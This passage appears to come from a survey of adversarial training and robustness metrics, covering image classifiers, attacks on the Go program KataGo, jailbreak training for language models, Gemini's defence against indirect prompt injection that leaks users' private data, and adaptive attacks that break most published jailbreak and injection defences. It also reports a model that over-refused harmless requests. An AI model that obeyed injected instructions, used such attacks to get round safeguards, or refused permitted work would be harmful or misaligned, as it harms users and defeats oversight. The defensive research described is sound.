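| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | No | 85.93% | 49.86% | 1.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.73% | 49.94% | 14.72% |
| VGG-16, ℓ∞ | No | 79.67% | 44.36% | 4.35% |
| VGG-16, ℓ∞ | Yes | 77.80% | 45.42% | 6.83% |

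On the WideResNet, the penalty raised accuracy under the training attack by less than 0.1 points but raised accuracy under all attacks by 13.6 points. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies were measured with AutoAttack, so a stronger version of the training attack would probably not have revealed the difference. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy by 13 points.

Without the penalty, the three ℓ∞-trained architectures rank in opposite orders on the two accuracies. The WideResNet has the highest accuracy under the training attack and the lowest under all attacks together, although the differences in the last column are only a few points.

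These results show that lowering variation during training can help, but they are weaker evidence that a developer could use variation to rank networks trained without the penalty.

### A bound for any two attacks

The variation bound requires the unseen perturbation set to contain the training set's perturbations, which rules out a pure colour change or a pure warp. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, drop this requirement. For an attack with perturbation set C, let d_C(x) be the greatest distance it can move the network's output scores h from their clean values:

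d_C(x) = max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

If attack 1 causes at least as much loss as attack 2, then with probability at least 1 − p over a random sample of n images,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of (d₁ + d₂) + B√(ln(2/p) / 2n)

M is again an upper limit on how fast the loss changes with the scores, and B is the largest possible loss. The last term allows for sampling error and is about 0.014 with 10,000 images, p = 5% and B = 1. By the triangle inequality, variation over the same set lies between d and 2d for each image.

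The usual losses don't fully meet these assumptions. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues note that cross-entropy generally has no upper limit, and that the error rate is bounded but jumps when the predicted class changes, so no finite M exists for it. A capped cross-entropy loss would meet both assumptions.

The bound also gives only limited support for logging d under the training attack. If attack 2 may leave an image unchanged, its worst-case loss is at least the clean loss. L₁ − L₂ is then at most the increase in loss that attack 1 causes over the clean loss, so d₁ alone is enough for the bound. When the unseen attack is the more harmful one, d₁ is the distance under that attack, which the developer can't compute. Logging d for the training attack is useful only if the two distances tend to rise and fall together, which is an empirical question.

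The experiments suggest that they often do. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained two WideResNets on CIFAR-10 against the same ℓ2 attack and penalised d in one of them:

| Penalty on d | ℓ2 (training attack) | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 1.24% |
| Yes | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 31.27% |

The networks have nearly identical accuracy under the training attack but differ by 30 points under all four attacks. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures come from the full AutoAttack. The warping and recolouring tests used only 20 gradient steps, compared with 100 in OODRobustBench, so masked gradients could account for part of the gain on those two attacks.

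Accuracy under the training attack can even fall as robustness to a wider set of attacks rises. In another experiment, WideResNets were trained against an ℓ∞ attack and tested with 12 attacks. A penalty on how far random noise moves the scores lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 50.98% to 40.59%, but raised the share of images that withstood all 12 attacks from 1.31% to 8.36%. Across five versions of the network, each with a different penalty or none, tau between the two measures is −0.6. For five networks trained against an ℓ2 attack, it is −0.2.

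### Fine-tuning on new attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues developed the penalty for continual robust training, in which a developer fine-tunes a network each time someone discovers a new attack. This fine-tuning can destroy robustness to earlier attacks. When they fine-tuned the two ℓ2-trained networks on the warping attack alone, ℓ2 accuracy fell by 24 points without the penalty and by less than 8 with it.

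They then fine-tuned both networks on ℓ∞ perturbations. Accuracy under the new attack was almost the same, at 41.63% without the penalty and 42.08% with it. Under the warping attack from the previous round, accuracy fell from 54.50% to 11.17% without the penalty, and from 61.50% to 47.33% with it. A developer who logged only accuracy under the current training attack would have seen almost no difference between the two networks. The developer would already have had the earlier attacks, and could have detected the loss by testing them on validation images after each epoch.

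## Trained attackers in Go programs and language models

An attack such as PGD follows the same procedure on every image, but an attacker can also be a program that learns. A developer can then train the attacker and the model in turns, each against the latest version of the other. The natural measure to compute during training is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves its goal, such as winning a game or making a language model send private data to a stranger.

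Like accuracy under any training attack, this rate can improve without the model becoming more robust, in this case because the attacker learns badly or stops training too soon.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo plays far better than people do, but an earlier attacker had won 97% of its games against a 2022 version, which misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones. That attacker loses to human amateurs. Attackers in Go can only make legal moves, so a new attacker is an adaptive attack with the same options as earlier ones.

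Tseng and colleagues started with this version of KataGo and this attacker and ran nine rounds of training. In each round they first trained KataGo, which played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off, and chose the checkpoint mainly by that win rate. Then they trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the new KataGo.

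In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat that round's attacker in more than 95% of games. In the ninth round, it won about 97% of its training games. Tseng and colleagues then tested the final version against three attackers it had not met. One was the next attacker in the sequence. The other two, called A and B here, started from earlier attackers and never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo. More "visits" mean that KataGo searches more before each move, which makes it stronger.

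| Attacker | Attacker's total training, in GPU-days | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacker in round nine | about 6,330 | 300 | about 3% |
| Next in the sequence | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| Next in the sequence | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| New attacker A | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| New attacker A | 1,401 | 4,096 | 4% |
| New attacker B | 2,434 | 512 | 91% |
| New attacker B | 2,434 | 4,096 | 5% |

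The training win rate predicted these results very poorly. The next attacker in the sequence won 42% of games even when KataGo searched about 200 times as much as in training.

Some robustness did carry over. The final KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, and attackers A and B were nearly harmless at 4,096 visits. By contrast, the original attacker still won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. But the defended KataGo was weaker than the undefended one, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each.

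The training win rate also stopped being informative before training ended. It stayed at about 97% throughout the ninth round, while KataGo's win rate with eight visits rose from 49% to 74%. A developer could therefore get more information from the same attacker by reducing KataGo's search, much as a larger ε makes a test on images harder. The experiment doesn't show whether the eight-visit win rate predicts results against new attackers.

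### Compute on each side

The final KataGo took 28,296 GPU-days to train, counting the attackers used in its training. The next attacker in the sequence took 26% as many GPU-days, attacker B took 9%, and attacker A took 5%.

These percentages make attacking seem to take little compute, partly because 21,681 of KataGo's GPU-days went into initially learning to play Go. In the nine rounds alone, the defence phases took 282 GPU-days and the attack phases took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the ninth round, KataGo trained for 85 GPU-days, and the attacker that then beat it trained for 1,005. But attacker B needed only 211 GPU-days beyond the original attacker's training, which someone else had already done.

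Tseng and colleagues use compute to define robustness. For a program π,

R(π, p) = the least compute that can train an attacker to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

where the attacker may not use more compute per move than π does. With p = 50%, the next attacker in the sequence shows that R is at most 7,337 GPU-days for the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. This is only an upper limit, since a cheaper attacker may exist.

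An attacker's success rate of 5% after 200 GPU-days of training is much weaker evidence of robustness than the same rate after 5,000 GPU-days. A log of the success rate should therefore include how long the attacker has trained against the current model.

### Attackers that get stuck

The training loop produces one attack success rate after a defence phase, when KataGo has just trained against the attacker, and another after the next attack phase, when the attacker has adapted to KataGo. The second rate is closer to what a developer wants to know, and it was much higher at the end of the experiment.

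The second rate can also be misleading. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained against, at least with 16 or more visits. Those three versions looked more robust than the final one, but the last attacker later beat every version, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers probably got stuck refining a strategy that only partly worked. The attackers in rounds six and eight also trained for only about 300 GPU-days each, less than a third as long as the last one.

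This resembles gradient masking. Testing old checkpoints against later attackers reveals the problem, but only afterwards. Training several attackers from different starting points would be a better check during the run, though it would add to the part of the loop that already uses the most compute.

An attacker that has gone a long time without progress may still find a weakness if training continues. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high visits.

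### KataGo's own retraining

As a milder defence, KataGo's developer also began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the known attack was under way, from December 2022. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo gradually became immune to the original attacker, but that the attacker could win again after further training. Each gain in win rate took more compute than it had against the undefended program, so the retraining offered some protection against new attacks too.

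Tseng and colleagues studied the next rounds of attack and retraining. Two new attackers beat KataGo's December 2023 version, one in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and the other in 91% at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both to the training data. Against the May 2024 version, the two attackers won 3% and 0% of games at the same visit counts. Another attacker, after 293 GPU-days of additional training, then won 75% of games against that version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

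The 3% and the 75% are a good comparison of fixed and adaptive testing because they come from the same version of KataGo with the same amount of search. The developer had fixed the known weaknesses almost completely, but the success rates of known attackers did not indicate how easily a new one could win.

An attacker trained against an earlier program can also fail against a new one that has no defence. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different architecture, a vision transformer, purely by self-play. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it when the program used 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program used 65,536 visits.

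### Why text attacks are hard to specify

Limiting an attack to small pixel changes keeps the right answer for an image the same and lets the attack search the permitted changes in small steps, but text has no equally convenient limit.

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can define some sets of attacks exactly, such as all strings of m tokens added to the end of a prompt. A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵐ such strings, or about 10⁹⁰ for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) argue that finding the worst string during training takes too much computation.

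This set also leaves out most of what an attacker could write. *MixAT* (2025) treats attacks that rephrase the whole prompt as a separate class, in which the attacker can choose any rephrasing. Nobody can list all the rephrasings of a request, and no simple distance determines whether a text is one of them.

A small change to a text can change the right answer, as when someone adds "not" to a film review. An attack that does this doesn't expose a weakness in the model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues designed two of their six classification tasks so that the attack could not change the right answer. For the other four, they checked a random sample by hand.

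### Adversarial training at different model sizes

Howe and colleagues turned language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes don't raise the success rate.

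Each round of adversarial training added 200 adversarial examples generated against the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The training attack was GCG, an automated attack that adds ten tokens to the end of a text.

On several tasks, the success rate of this attack fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% at all model sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but used more compute.

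Whether this robustness carried over depended on the test attack and on the size of the model. Here is what happened after training with GCG:

| Test attack | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger version of GCG | Carried over | Carried over |
| BEAST, a weaker attack | Carried over | Carried over |
| GCG tokens placed 90% of the way through the text | Improved slowly or levelled off | Mostly carried over |
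| GCG tokens placed at the start | Did not carry over reliably | Did not carry over reliably |

The success rate of the training attack predicted the results fairly well when the added tokens stayed at the end, but it could not predict the results for other positions. A small and a large model could have the same success rate in training and very different rates when the added tokens were moved slightly. The results for tokens at the start come from a single random seed because that test took a lot of compute.

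Training with a weak attack helped much less. When Howe and colleagues trained models with random tokens and tested them with GCG, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models. Larger models, against which GCG had succeeded less often before the training, benefited less.

Unseen attacks can also differ in length from those used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Fu and colleagues, who found in theory and in practice that training on added text of one length protects against much longer additions, up to a length that grows with the square of the training length.

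Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of spam examples as the developer trains for longer. When attacker compute was plotted against developer compute on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The results were more favourable to the defence for larger models, and the researchers think the defence could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. A success rate measured in training with a fixed number of attack steps misses these patterns because it doesn't cover attackers who run the attack for longer.

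### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search through text. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their training attack adds a small perturbation δᵢ to each embedding, with a limit on its Euclidean length:

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, where ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

Here v₁ to vₙ are the tokens of the prompt, E gives their embeddings, and ε is 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. Embeddings can change in small steps, so a method much like PGD works on them. One attack takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also works with embeddings, on the grounds that finding strong text attacks during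 training still takes a lot of computation.

For a harmful request x, the attack looks for the δ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most probable. Training then reduces

log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y | x + δ)

where y is a refusal and f gives the model's probability for an answer. A model could reduce this loss by refusing every request, so one version of the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations. Another version, CAPO, uses a different loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

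The perturbed prompt has as many tokens as the original, so the perturbations used in training include no attacks that add text. Robustness to such attacks must therefore transfer from a different set of perturbations, and for images this transfer is often weak. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, using GCG and two attacks that produce more varied text, AutoDAN and PAIR.

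The robustness carried over well to unseen attacks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr-7B after CAT, compared with 40% against a model trained with R2D2. None of the attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini after CAPO. Training Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations didn't improve its robustness, so the perturbations seem to have helped.

However, robustness didn't carry over uniformly. PAIR still had a high success rate on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B after CAT. And with only 40 requests, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

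Xhonneux and colleagues also compared the loss under the embedding attack with the loss under GCG for versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. They found a correlation of 0.99 and take it as a sign that the embedding attack, which needs less compute, could replace GCG when evaluating models. That would make the embedding-attack loss a very useful measure during training, but the evidence is limited. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of 0.99 gives with only four data points. All the points come from one model and one training method, and the results for PAIR on Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B suggest that the relation may not hold for other attacks.

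One-step training attacks did about as well as ten-step attacks in this setting, unlike FGSM training on images, which can collapse.

An attack success rate can also be low because the model refuses too much. The R2D2 model refused many harmless requests when they were phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in its training data were, but answered the same requests when they were phrased in another style. Its low attack success rates were therefore partly due to the style of the test requests. Developers can check for this by logging refusals of harmless requests alongside the attack success rate.

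### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Later work tested language models that use tools such as email. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an incoming message. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. They defined success clearly, counting an attack only if the model made a correct tool call that gave the attacker the user's private information.

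Google DeepMind generated attacks with three automated methods (TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search) and trained Gemini on examples of safe responses to them. It also used reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that used an email tool, but none that used a calendar tool.

Before running new attacks, they tested Gemini 2.5 on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These involved five tools that were not in the adversarial training data. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then they ran the three methods again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5:

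| Tool | Attack method | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the training data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (not in the training data) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on the fixed set alone. An attacker who used the best of the three methods would have succeeded in 54% of email tests and 95% of calendar tests.

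The 18% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table, because it is an average over many prompts, while each of those figures is for the most successful attack text the method found. The tools and the kinds of private information also differed. The gap would probably be smaller if the comparison used the same tools and the best text from the fixed set.

Some of the robustness carried over to the calendar tool, where Beam Search stopped working and Actor Critic succeeded much less often, although TAP was hardly affected. Across all six rows, the success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues describe as a 47% reduction. The two models also differ in general abilities, so adversarial training may not account for all of the change. The same three methods produced the training data, so the results show little about entirely different kinds of attack,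 as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

An adaptive attack isn't always stronger than a non-adaptive one. Shi and colleagues had earlier used the same three methods to test eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, such as filters and warnings. In 8 of the 24 combinations of defence and method, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than attacks developed against the undefended one. The researchers suspect a problem like gradient masking. The higher of the two attack success rates is therefore the safer measure.

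Adaptive tests of this kind may be affordable during training. TAP needed about 2,160 queries to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5 for each tool, and a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. A developer could run TAP against a few checkpoints and log its success rate. If the developer then trained the model further on those attacks, the success rate would again measure robustness to the training attack. Testing whether that robustness carries over to unseen attacks would require a method not used in training.

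### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some defend against prompt injections and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to give harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

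Three of the 12 defences train the model on adversarial examples. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. An adaptive attack in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. For these defences, a low success rate for known attacks was not a useful sign of robustness to adaptive ones.

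The attacker's knowledge of the defence can also affect how often attacks succeed. MELON, which detects injections by running the model twice, let through 76% of attacks from an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95% from one with full knowledge of it. Attacks on PIGuard, a filter, succeeded 71% of the time, somewhat less often than attacks on the other defences.

Nasr and colleagues explain the failures of the trained defences by comparing them with adversarial training for images. In their view, training against a fixed or weak set of attacks doesn't generalise, and only training that optimises attacks inside the loop has given meaningful robustness, limited to the kinds of attack used there. The experiments in Go suggest that even this can be too optimistic, because the attackers in the loop also have to search the set of legal moves well enough. Tseng and colleagues trained attackers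 inside the loop, and the set of legal moves never changed, but new attackers still won.

The 12 results can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differ and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They also deliberately gave the attacker plenty of compute. This is a sensible way to test whether a defence can be broken, but it doesn't show how much more compute an attacker needs because of the defence. That amount could differ considerably between two defences with the same 95% attack success rate, as KataGo's results at different numbers of visits illustrate.

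Defences can still be easier to break than automated adaptive attacks suggest. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This shows that weaknesses remained where the search had failed, but not that a typical person is better than the search, because the people had many more attempts between them.
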